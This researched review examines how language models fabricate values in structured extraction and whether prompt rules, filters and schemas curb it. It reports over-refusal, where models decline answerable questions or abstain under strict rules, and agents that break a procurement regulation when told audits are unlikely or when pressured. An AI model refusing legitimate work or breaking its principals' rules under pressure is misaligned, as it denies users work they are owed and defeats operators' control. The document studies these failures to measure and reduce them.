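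The study's advice on self-checking is less well supported. Each model reviewed its own answers against the passage and rejected those it considered unsupported. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this review becomes useful at about 14 billion parameters, but Qwen 14B's recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000 after it. A review that only removes values can't recover missed ones, so something else must have changed between the two measurements.

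### Real information in the wrong place

Scientific papers contain many similar measurements, and a model can put a real measurement in the wrong record. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of experiments on cold spraying, which fires metal powder at a surface so fast that it bonds without melting. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted up to 144 fields per experiment. Automatic checks then flagged the riskiest articles for people to label by hand.

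To estimate the errors in articles that the checks had not flagged, the researchers randomly chose 20 of them. People found 80 experiments in these articles and the model found 77, of which 69 matched. The other eight look like inventions in the score, but every number was real, and they all seem to come from two articles. In one, the model split six experiments into twelve by recording strength and hardness separately. In the other, it extracted two results that the article had quoted from earlier work, which the instructions excluded.

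Field-level accuracy averaged 94.55%, but this includes fields that were correctly left empty. Among non-empty fields, precision was 84.95% and recall was 79.07%. If these averages were calculated over all fields pooled together, only about 16% to 26% of fields had a value, so a model that always returned null would have been at least 74% accurate.

Precision of 84.95% means about 15% of the filled fields disagreed with the human labels. One frequent cause was the model's verbosity. People left catch-all fields such as "Powder Morphology Other" blank unless they had something to add, but the model often filled them with summaries of information it had already entered elsewhere. A scorer would count such a summary as a value in a field that should be null, although its content came from the article.

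These rates make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the sample left out the flagged articles. In articles that people re-labelled for other reasons, they removed 119 of 667 extracted experiments (18%). Many of these, too, were real results that didn't qualify. For instance, the model mistook a hotter spraying process for cold spraying.

A value can also be true but come from outside the document. Scidonia's *Ghost Entities*, an undated company blog post, describes a test of three models on eight documents. The models extracted entities (such as people and languages), events and relationships, and cited a supporting phrase for each item. The cited phrase gave no support for 11.5% of the relationships extracted by GPT-5.4, 1.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% of those by Gemini 3 Pro.

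Most of the flagged examples that Scidonia checked were true. A Wikipedia article about language models cites many papers, and GPT-5.4 supplied their authors from memory while citing only the titles. Of the 231 relationships it extracted from that article, 169 were unsupported. This is the same mistake as adding the 20% tax rate to the Marlow invoice, and checking only whether the value was true would miss it.

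The 11.5% includes some items that did appear elsewhere in the document but for which the model cited the wrong phrase, so it is not strictly a fabrication rate. The rate also varies widely between documents, and eight are too few to establish how often GPT-5.4 would invent values when processing invoices.

### Filters for invented values

Some teams automatically remove suspicious values before anyone uses the database. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, use Claude Sonnet 4 to collect data on solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. Their software first searches the source paper for each extracted number and deletes any it can't find. To allow for differences in format, the search accepts 21%, 21.3% or 0.213 as support for an efficiency of 21.3%, so an invented 21.3% would pass if the paper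 mentioned 21% for any reason.

The second check uses physics. Under standard test lighting, a cell's efficiency in per cent follows from three other measurements:

efficiency = current density × voltage × fill factor ÷ 100

Current density is in milliamps per square centimetre, voltage in volts, and the fill factor (a measure of how close the cell comes to its theoretical maximum power) in per cent. A cell with 24 milliamps per square centimetre, 1.10 volts and a fill factor of 80% should have an efficiency of 21.1%. If the model took the voltage from a neighbouring cell whose voltage was 1.05, the formula would give 20.2%. The software discards an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would discard this one.

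The formula can often detect a real number assigned to the wrong cell, which the search can't. But a model could calculate a missing efficiency from the other three values. The result would satisfy the formula, so only the search might catch it.

After filtering, 99.6% of the 4,279 model-extracted entries tested satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 entries that people had collected earlier. The software had already discarded model-extracted entries that failed, so this doesn't show that the model was more accurate. Some human entries failed because curators had recorded averages over several cells, and averages need not fit the formula.

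Shabih and colleagues also tested the unfiltered model on 20 papers describing 101 cells. They report precision above 0.9 in every category of field, though some individual fields scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.950 for efficiency but 0.773 for the band gap, which determines what light the material absorbs. But they calculated precision only for fields that had a value in both the answer key and the output, so inventing a band gap for a cell whose paper gave none would not affect the score.

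People also struggled with the task. When thirteen perovskite researchers labelled papers, all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed because they couldn't tell which measurements belonged to the same cell. The model's precision matched or exceeded that of the best individual experts. But the comparison may favour the model, because the experts started from forms that an early version of the pipeline had filled in, and any of its errors they missed could have ended up in the answer key.

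Deleting implausible values can also remove correct ones. Price and colleagues describe an aluminium sample that stretched by 60.3% before breaking, compared with an average of 4.7% for similar samples. Their software flagged the figure, but a person found that the article reported it and that an additional treatment explained it. An automatic filter would have deleted a genuine and scientifically interesting result.

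*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter form of the search for legal citations. Courts can cite the same law in several ways, so a plain text search would reject many correct citations. The researchers convert the citations in Italian tax judgments and in the model's output to standard identifiers, then delete any citation from the output that the judgment doesn't contain. The filter can't detect when the model attaches a citation to the wrong legal issue, which matters because the system splits each judgment into separate issues.

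Scidonia asked a model to check each item against its cited phrase, and reports that this reduced the share of GPT-5.4's extracted relationships that were unsupported from 11.5% to 0.2%. The company doesn't say who or what graded the results. If a similar model graded them, part of the improvement could come from the checker and the grader making the same mistakes.

### Wrong values in text, images and recordings

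*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues) compares 21 models on 5,000 questions about text, 209 about page images and 115 about recorded meetings, though one model could not be tested on the meetings. Its main score, value accuracy, is the share of values in the answer key that a model reproduced exactly and in the right position.

| Source | Best model | Value accuracy | Score with credit for partly matching words |
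|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 0.830 | 0.884 |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 0.672 | 0.837 |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.237 | 0.464 |

The 17% of values that the best model got wrong on text were not necessarily invented, because the scoring also marks correct answers wrong when their wording differs from the key. One example question asks whether two film directors have the same nationality, and the output must include six values: their names, their nationalities, a yes-or-no answer and a one-sentence explanation. A model that answered perfectly but worded the explanation differently would score five out of six, or 83%. "United States" would also count as wrong where the key has "American".

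The score also depends on the order of items in a list. If a model returned Marlow's toner before its copier paper, every description, quantity and price could count as wrong, even though all of them are on the invoice. Outputs that don't fit the schema score zero.

Some of the errors are closer to fabrication. In one meeting, the speakers described a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". Another model added "American" to "country music artist", which the source text did not support. Singh and colleagues don't report how many errors were of this kind.

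Every model received text, either software transcriptions of the page images or accurate transcripts of the meetings, so the lower scores on images and recordings don't measure how well models see or hear. Length probably contributed to the poor results on meetings, whose transcripts averaged 7,373 tokens, compared with 919 for the text questions. It can't explain the lower scores on images, because their transcriptions averaged only 527 tokens. Much of the gap between image and text scores comes from requiring exact wording, since partial credit brings the best image score close to the best text score.

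The researchers' company also makes one of the models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

### What scanned pages add

Real scans introduce errors before extraction begins. Companies often use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn a scan into text, then give that text to a language model. If the OCR software reads invoice number 4471 as 4477, a model that copies 4477 has followed its source, but the database still has the wrong number. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell whether the software misread a digit or the model invented one.

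Searching the OCR text for an extracted value such as 4477 won't show whether the OCR misread the number, because 4477 will be in that text either way. A person has to check the original page. Even then, if a purchase-order number is faded, it may be unclear whether the model misread the digits or guessed them. Invention is clearest when the field is blank on the page, because the software had no characters to misread.

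Models that accept images can skip OCR. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on business documents and found that powerful models could do about as well from the image alone. Skipping OCR removes one source of error, but it also removes the text that a company would search for a quotation. A company might therefore want to keep running OCR as an independent check. If the OCR text and the model's output differ on a digit, a clerk can look at that part of the scan.

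Price and colleagues gave their model only the text of each article, so it missed experiments whose results appeared only in figures. It also missed dimensions of test specimens that appeared only in drawings, which is where articles often show them. Accuracy for these fields was between 61% and 74%.

### Errors in copying complete data

A model can alter values even when nothing is missing or hard to read. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, studied an AI travel agent that had a complete list of flights and only had to present it. The experiment ran 50 queries with each of four presentation methods, for 200 trials in total.

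In three of the methods, the model wrote out the flights itself. In these 150 trials, 11% to 13% of the table's cells were corrupted, with errors including wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. In the fourth method, software sent the original data directly to the user's screen, so the model could not change it.

The 11% to 13% therefore mixes altered values with omissions, and a follow-up suggests that omissions can account for most of the errors. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) used 24 scripted conversations in which a user gradually narrowed down a list of flights. In one version of the system, Gemini 2.5 Flash retyped the matching flights after each request. In the other, it only translated the request into search filters, and ordinary software selected and displayed the rows. The retyping version got 45.7% of 339 responses completely right,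 and the filter version got 92.3%.

The number of rows made the biggest difference. When the model had to pick out afternoon departures, it succeeded 83% of the time with a list of five flights and 6% of the time with a list of 100. A response failed if even one row was missing, so the 6% success rate doesn't mean that 94% of the flights were wrong.

Hoang examined 99 failed responses from the tests of table size. In 96 of them every row was real, but the model had typically left some rows out. In one conversation it showed 55 of 74 flights, and when the user then asked for afternoon departures, it worked from its shortened list and returned 45 flights instead of the correct 11. Corrupted flight identifiers were much rarer and appeared in 25 of 943 responses (2.7%). The model invented whole tables only when it had never received the requested data.

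More capable models handled longer tables. GPT-4o mini began to fail with fewer than 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still got half of its responses right with 198. All of the tested models are now old, so current ones may handle longer tables. Hoang works for the company that runs the travel agent, and the company uses the version that performed better.

Whichever model an accounts department uses, the safer way to show a manager 100 unpaid invoices, for example, is to let the agent choose the filter and have the software copy the rows from the database.

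### Which rates can be compared

The table converts the main results into error rates. Only some of them can be compared, because the studies divide by different things.

| Source | Model | Error rate | Denominator | What the rate includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters | 73% to 85% | Values returned, in nine runs | Includes wrong values for fields that were present |
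| Price and colleagues | o4-mini | 15% | Non-empty fields returned, from 20 articles | Includes redundant text |
| Scidonia | GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | Relationships returned, from eight documents | Includes items supported elsewhere in the document |
| Shabih and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | Efficiencies present in both the key and the output, from 20 papers | Leaves out values invented for blank fields |
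| Singh and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 17% | Values in the key, for 5,000 text questions | Includes omissions, rewording and reordering |
| Hoang, workshop paper | Travel agent's model | 11% to 13% | Table cells, in 150 trials | Includes missing rows |
| Hoang, follow-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3% | 339 whole responses | Consists mostly of real rows in an incomplete or wrong set |

The rates in the first three rows are calculated as a share of what the model returned. They roughly indicate how much of each database would need correcting, but they don't show which model invents more, because the documents differ in how many fields they leave blank. The 5% for solar cells isn't comparable with these rates because its denominator excludes the blank fields where inventions are most likely. Hoang's two rates can't show a decline between the studies, because one is measured per cell and the other per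 whole response.

None of the seven rates uses the number of absent fields as its denominator, so none can be compared with the median fabrication rate of 25.8% that Roig found with synthetic documents. The hydropower data could provide a comparable rate, because the answer key shows which of the 3,553 fields (17 in each of 209 passages) should be null.

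## Does telling a model not to fabricate work?

Many of the systems described so far had a rule against fabrication in their prompts and still returned invented values. The models might have invented more without it, but few researchers have tested the same model on the same material with and without the rule. In most of these experiments, the rule reduced fabrication, sometimes to zero. But it had little effect on two models, and others began to miss facts that were in the text.

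### A long novel with invented facts

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a long series of novels, and asked four models 30 questions about the text. The text states some of the answers, implies others and contains nothing about the rest. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them from Balzac's novels during training.

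Both versions of the prompt told the model to give the most logical inference when the story did not state an answer. One version also told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story did not imply an answer either. It also banned any assumption beyond the text and added "Don't make it up."

The table shows the results without the rule and then with it, averaged over texts that filled between 10% and 100% of each model's maximum length. The fabrication rate is 100% minus the published faithfulness score.

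| Model | Fabrication rate on missing facts | Stated facts answered correctly | Inferences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% → 10.2% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3% → 8.8% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% → 13.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% → 17.6% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% |

The rule cut GPT-5 mini's fabrication rate by more than half and DeepSeek's by about a third. It made no real difference to Gemini or Claude.

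These rates are less precise than 100 quizzes per model under each prompt would suggest, because the quizzes apparently reused the same 30 questions, of which about ten concerned missing facts. One question that a model always gets wrong could therefore raise its rate by about ten percentage points, which may explain most of Gemini's steady 13%.

The added text forbids invention, but it also gives the model a fixed phrase to use when an answer is missing, which the standard prompt lacked. The improvement may have come mostly from the phrase. A third prompt that offered the phrase without the ban would have separated the two effects. The distinction matters for extraction because a schema may not allow the model to say that a value is missing.

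### The cost in missed facts

The rule made GPT-5 mini fabricate less but over-abstain more. With the longest text, 272,000 tokens, its fabrication rate fell from 27% to 10%, but the share of questions about stated facts that it answered correctly also fell, from 89% to 72%. With equal numbers of questions about facts that were and weren't in the text, the model would lose one correct answer for every fabrication the rule prevented.

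Most documents have more stated values than missing ones, so the trade-off can be worse in practice. Suppose GPT-5 mini's average rates applied to the earlier example of 1,000 fields, with 100 absent.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invented values, out of 100 absent fields | 26 | 10 |
| Missed or wrong values, out of 900 stated ones | 32 | 87 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |

The rule prevents 16 inventions and loses 55 correct values. It would raise accuracy only if more than 28% of the fields were absent. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but an invented purchase-order number may cost an accounts department more than a missing one. The rule would still be worth having if the invented number cost at least three and a half times as much.

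Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax" and describe it as a general effect of such prompts, but only one of their four models had a large loss. In some of their tests on maximum-length texts, GPT-5 mini fabricated nothing but also answered every question about stated facts incorrectly. But each of those tests was a single quiz, and in one case the model had scored zero on stated facts even without the rule.

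A model can also refuse too many questions without being instructed to abstain. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark, in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers on one task but refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. Giving such a model a strict rule against fabrication would probably do more harm than good.

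### Telling older models to abstain

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) found a stronger effect in three older OpenAI models. The test had 50 factual questions, only ten of which came with enough context to answer them. For the other 40, either the context was empty, lacked the answer or contained two contradictory answers, or the question pressed the model to answer confidently without evidence. One version of the system prompt told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

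| Model | Hallucinations without the instruction | With it | Answerable questions declined with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 of 50 (50%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19 of 50 (38%) | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |

The percentages understate how often the models guessed, because ten of the 50 questions had a proper answer. GPT-4o answered 15 of the 40 questions it should have declined, or 37.5%.

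However, many of these answers were not fabrications. Ten of GPT-4o mini's 19 hallucinations came from questions with contradictory sources, where the model picked one source's answer. A clerk would want to know about the contradiction, but the answer did come from a source, unlike PO-20931. The other nine were guesses on the 30 questions where the answer was missing, and the instruction eliminated those too.

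The 10% over-abstention rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is one question out of ten. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to 45%. Hintsanen also tested only one wording of the instruction. A milder one might have avoided the refusal or allowed more guesses.

In a larger test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 general-knowledge questions with no context. Without the instruction, they answered every one, and Hintsanen counts all of these answers as hallucinations. That seems harsh, since someone who asks a general question without supplying a document usually wants an answer from general knowledge. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, still answered 38.

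Hintsanen proposes adding a software gate, which blocks an answer if repeated attempts disagree, if rephrasing the question changes the answer, or if the answer shares few words with the context. The gate helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then declined all 100 context-free questions. Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is enough alone, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the instruction alone was as accurate on the 50 questions as both together. The combination also needs about 22 model calls per question.

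### Rewriting résumés without embellishment

The rule is harder to follow when rewriting a résumé, because the task invites exaggeration. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had models adapt 25 synthetic résumés to job advertisements designed to encourage fabrication. One advertisement called for experience with both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which might lead a model to add a service the candidate had never used.

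Detection software found 62 incidents, or 2.48 per résumé, when GPT-4.1 nano ran at temperature 0 with no rules in the prompt. The software found none when the prompt included rules, including ones against adding educational details and creating a new company.

Indukuri and Agrawal also built four other defences, such as code that reverts a job description if a new cloud provider appears in it. They write that their tests with other models and temperatures show that the prompt-only result does not generalise. But those tests only compared using no defences with using all five, so they don't show how the prompt rules alone would perform with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B or a higher temperature.

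Some indirect evidence supports their view. With all five defences active, GPT-4.1 nano once added technologies that did not yet exist at the time of the job when run at temperature 0. At temperature 1.0, it did so four times. The defence against this error relies on dates in the prompt, so the model may have followed its prompt less reliably at the higher temperature, but four incidents in 25 résumés are too few to be sure.

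The test also had only 25 résumés, so even with a result of zero, up to about 11% of similar résumés could contain a detectable incident. The detectors covered only a few kinds of error. Of the 62 original incidents, 55 were terms from a new cloud provider, and the other seven were technologies released after the job had ended. The software also checked for lost bullet points and changed company names or job titles, but it could not detect an invented certificate or performance figure. One of the prompt rules called for metrics that are "realistic for the time period", which a made-up 30% saving could satisfy.

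The results also don't show how much GPT-4.1 nano still rewrote once it had the rules. A model that returned every résumé unchanged would have scored zero too, just as an extraction model would by returning null for every field.

### Images and clinical records

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three small open models questions whose answers were not in the accompanying image. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points. InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of the questions without the instruction and 65.5% with it, so it still answered about a third.

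The position of the instruction also mattered. Both InternVL models refused about eight percentage points more often when the instruction came before the question, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 15 points more often when it came after. A developer can easily test both positions.

A vaguer instruction, to refuse any request that "should not be answered", raised refusals by 18 to 41 points. For the smallest model, it worked better than the instruction about evidence. The models may therefore simply have become more willing to refuse, without inspecting the image more closely. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests had much less effect, so the models responded to what the instruction asked for, not just to the word "refuse".

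Clinical systems use similar rules, but two recent papers show how little is known about what the rules do on their own. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that gives a model all the numbers it may mention and tells it to add nothing else. Software then rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The paper relies on the filter rather than the instruction to limit fabrication, and acknowledges that neither prevents the model from misinterpreting a genuine number.

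*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* reports that additional context greatly reduced hallucinated codes when GPT-5 read reports of brain operations. Some of these codes did not exist, and others were real but did not fit the operation. Detailed coding rules seemed to help more than example sentences. These rules explain how to code an operation, so their success is little evidence of whether forbidding fabrication works. They may reduce hallucinated codes simply by helping the model identify the right one.

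### One rule among many

A real extraction prompt usually contains the rule against fabrication along with dozens of others about date formats, currencies and field names. In addition to the questions about invented solar systems, Eliav tested how many rules a model can follow at once. Five models had to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules that software could check, such as a word limit, a required closing sentence and lists of forbidden words. The table shows the share of responses that obeyed every rule.

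| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, every model's rate of perfect responses falls to zero at 80 rules, but four of the 800 responses at that level were perfect. No responses were perfect at 120 rules.

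The models may still have followed most of the rules. If a model obeyed each rule 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would obey all 80 rules in 45% of its responses. At 95% per rule, it would do so in under 2%. Some decline in full compliance is therefore inevitable as rules are added.

But adding rules also seems to make each one less likely to be obeyed. Under the same assumption of independence, Sonnet 5's results correspond to obeying 99.4% of rules when there are ten and 96.5% when there are 40. The rate fell even though most of the added rules were easier than the original five.

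Eliav doesn't report how often the models broke each rule, and none of the rules concerned fabrication. A developer with a 40-rule prompt should expect most outputs to break at least one rule, but can't tell from this experiment whether the null rule would be one of them. Shortening the prompt is an easy precaution, especially if software can handle some of the rules afterwards, such as converting dates.

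### Wording and competing pressures

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that a stern prohibition was not the safest wording for a rule about code comments rather than fabrication, though developers often assume it is. The researchers added the rule to AGENTS.md files, which hold developers' standing instructions for coding agents, in 86 programming tasks. It required the agent to put a particular comment in every Python function it wrote or changed. The researchers worded the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task.

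| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct instruction with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Condition ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

Each figure is the share of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording.

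The extraction rule is most naturally worded as a condition ("if the value is missing, return null") or a prohibition ("never invent a value"). The prohibition style did worst in the study by Tsuchida and colleagues. A direct instruction, such as "for every field, return either the printed value or null", is easy to try, but the study is weak evidence that it would work better. It tested only one sentence per style, and its prohibition was an awkward double negative that required the agent to add something, whereas a ban on fabrication requires the agent to withhold something. For Opus 5, the difference between the direct instruction and the prohibition was also not statistically significant.

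A model that follows a rule in isolation may break it when the prompt also gives it a reason to. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing agents under a regulation that required them to use certified suppliers, whose prices were almost double. When the prompt presented the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time, and the worst complied 83% of the time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Pressure from managers and employees also caused large drops in compliance.

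An invoice system can contain similar pressures. Its prompt might call for complete records, or a clerk might add that the bill has to go out today, and an empty purchase-order field gets in the way of both. Okamoto and colleagues did not test fabrication, but their results are a reason to test the null rule within the full prompt rather than on its own.

### Is a fabrication ban a countable rule?

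*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examines how well a GPT-4o agent followed its system prompt in conversations about people's careers. The two studies, run in 2025 with different prompts, produced 17,930 turns. The researchers distinguish countable rules, such as a limit on reply length, from rules about manner, such as challenging people gently.

Countable rules had more effect. In the study whose prompt set a limit of two sentences, 72% of replies met it, compared with 24% in the study whose prompt only advised against long responses. By contrast, the agent challenged people in about 1% of its turns whether or not the prompt asked it to, and it praised them in 52% of turns despite an instruction not to validate everything automatically.

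The agent also broke some countable rules, so the division is less clean than the paper's summary suggests. One prompt allowed only one question at a time, but 39% of the agent's turns under it contained several. The same prompt required at least 15 responses from each participant per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. The rule about praise may have had some effect, since the rate was 84% under the other prompt's milder wording. But the two studies had different participants, so the prompts may not explain all of these differences.

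A ban on fabrication is partly like a countable rule and partly like a rule about manner. Someone with the invoice can count every breach, as they could count sentences. But a reader can tell from the output alone that a reply has too many sentences, and can't tell that a purchase-order number such as PO-20931 was invented. To obey the ban, the model also has to judge whether the document supports a value, which is harder than keeping a reply short. If the distinction holds, "do not make anything up" should work more like a rule about manner, and "return null for any field not printed on the page" more like a countable rule.

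Requiring a quotation with each value, as some of the systems described earlier do, makes violations of the ban easier to count, because software can check part of the rule on every invoice. Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting rules about manner in a similar way. They promise that someone will notice when models break the new versions, but not that models will follow them more often.

Agents can also break rules more often as a task goes on. Early in a session, 82% of the career agent's replies met the two-sentence limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. An agent that processes a long batch of invoices in one conversation might also become less compliant, so a test on the first few invoices could overstate how well it follows the rules.

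### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

The best-known explanation is that training and testing reward guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, comparing models to students taking an exam. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank, however small p is. Developers who choose among models by their test scores will therefore favour the ones that guess.

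Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If the test tells the model to answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points, which gives:

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model with 60% confidence should leave a blank.

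Extraction tests often have better incentives than the exam in this argument, because a correct null can earn credit, as it does in the July ExtractBench. Suppose a scan is so faint that a model assigns a 60% probability to there being no tax rate and a 30% probability to a 20% rate. Returning null then has the higher expected score. However, ExtractBench penalizes an invention no more than an omission, so if the model assigned a slightly higher probability to a 20% rate than to null, guessing would have the higher expected score. A buyer who would prefer a blank in that case has to penalize inventions more heavily than omissions.

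The explanation accounts better for what models do by default than for what they do under an explicit rule. GPT-4o guessed on 15 of Hintsanen's 40 unanswerable questions, but on none of them after one instruction was added. It was able to abstain without further training, whatever its earlier training had rewarded. Models also learn to follow instructions, and whether a particular model guesses depends on which habit is stronger.

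Another difficulty with the exam argument is that it assumes a model has some sense of how likely it is to be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that models sometimes lack this sense. The researchers trained models to refuse questions that they had previously answered wrongly. When the wrong answers drew on what a model had learned about the subject, the trained models refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The paper attributes this to the models' internal states, which vary with the subject on these questions and so share no common pattern that training could link to refusal. The questions tested memory rather than document extraction, but an invented tax rate of 20% may be a similar case, since it comes from real knowledge of British invoices.

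In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), six older models were told to open files one at a time, and none did so in 60 sessions. Shin blames training that rewards the text of a reply without checking what the model did to produce it. The null rule could fail in the same way if a model returned null after reading only the first page. But Shin goes too far in calling the problem inevitable under such training, since models followed a different procedural instruction, to keep an audit trail, 97% of the time.

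If rewards cause the guessing, training that favours refusals should reduce it. Suresh and colleagues tested this with their image questions and found that such training increased refusals by more than the instructions had. It also produced replies that contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. On the Marlow invoice, the equivalent would be a note that the purchase-order number is missing, next to a field containing PO-20931.

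## Does a required output format override the rule?

In most of the experiments above, a model could follow the rule by writing "Not mentioned in the text or story" or by declining to answer. If a schema allows neither, a model that can't find a value has to break either the rule or the schema. In the main study of this conflict, a leading model that hardly ever fabricated in prose did so every time in required fields. Later tests suggest that this result depends heavily on what the fields ask for and on whether the schema has an entry for missing values.

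### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed thirteen models a series of social media posts and asked how people had reacted. One post came with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the models could not see the text of any reply. Usman counts any specific claim about what people said or felt as a fabrication. The post and the question stayed the same, and only the format of the answer changed:

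- In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences and could say that it had no replies to judge from.
- In the schema with escape values, every field had a permitted entry that let the model fill it without inventing anything. This was "insufficient evidence" in closed lists of options and null elsewhere.
- In the schema with required fields, the model had to pick a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote. No field had an entry for missing information.

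The table shows the share of answers that contained a fabrication, starting with the models that fabricated least in prose. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus 4.8 had 53 with each schema.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
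| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Usman calls the last column the coerced fabrication rate. The escape utilization rate is 100% minus the middle column, so it is 100% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Sonnet.

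The format's effect was clearest in GPT-5.5. It fabricated once in 40 trials when answering in prose, and never when the format offered escape values. When the fields were required, it described the reaction as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

For most of the other models, the format can't be the main cause of fabrication. Seven of the thirteen fabricated in at least 92% of their prose answers, so required fields could raise their rates only slightly. Usman's claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" fits GPT-5.5 well and Gemma 4 e4B to some extent, but it explains little about Llama 3.2 3B, which fabricated every time in every format.

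Small differences between the prose column and the others are also unreliable, because a judge model scored the prose while ordinary code scored the schemas. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, which is enough to trust an increase from 2% to 100% but not one from 95% to 100%.

### When the prompt forbids guessing

Usman also tested a version of the rule, a system prompt that told the models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when they had no data on reactions. When the models answered in prose, the prompt cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. When they had to fill in required fields, it had no effect on four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Phi-4 went from always fabricating to never fabricating, by returning null in every field even though the schema didn't allow it. Opus fabricated little even without the prompt.

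This part of the study had only ten trials per model. A model that fabricated in all ten could still have a true fabrication rate as low as about 70%, so the instruction may have helped a little, but too little to detect in so few trials. The comparison with prose is also less reliable than it looks, because the 39% comes from an earlier version of the task, and the prose rates in the table above average 75%.

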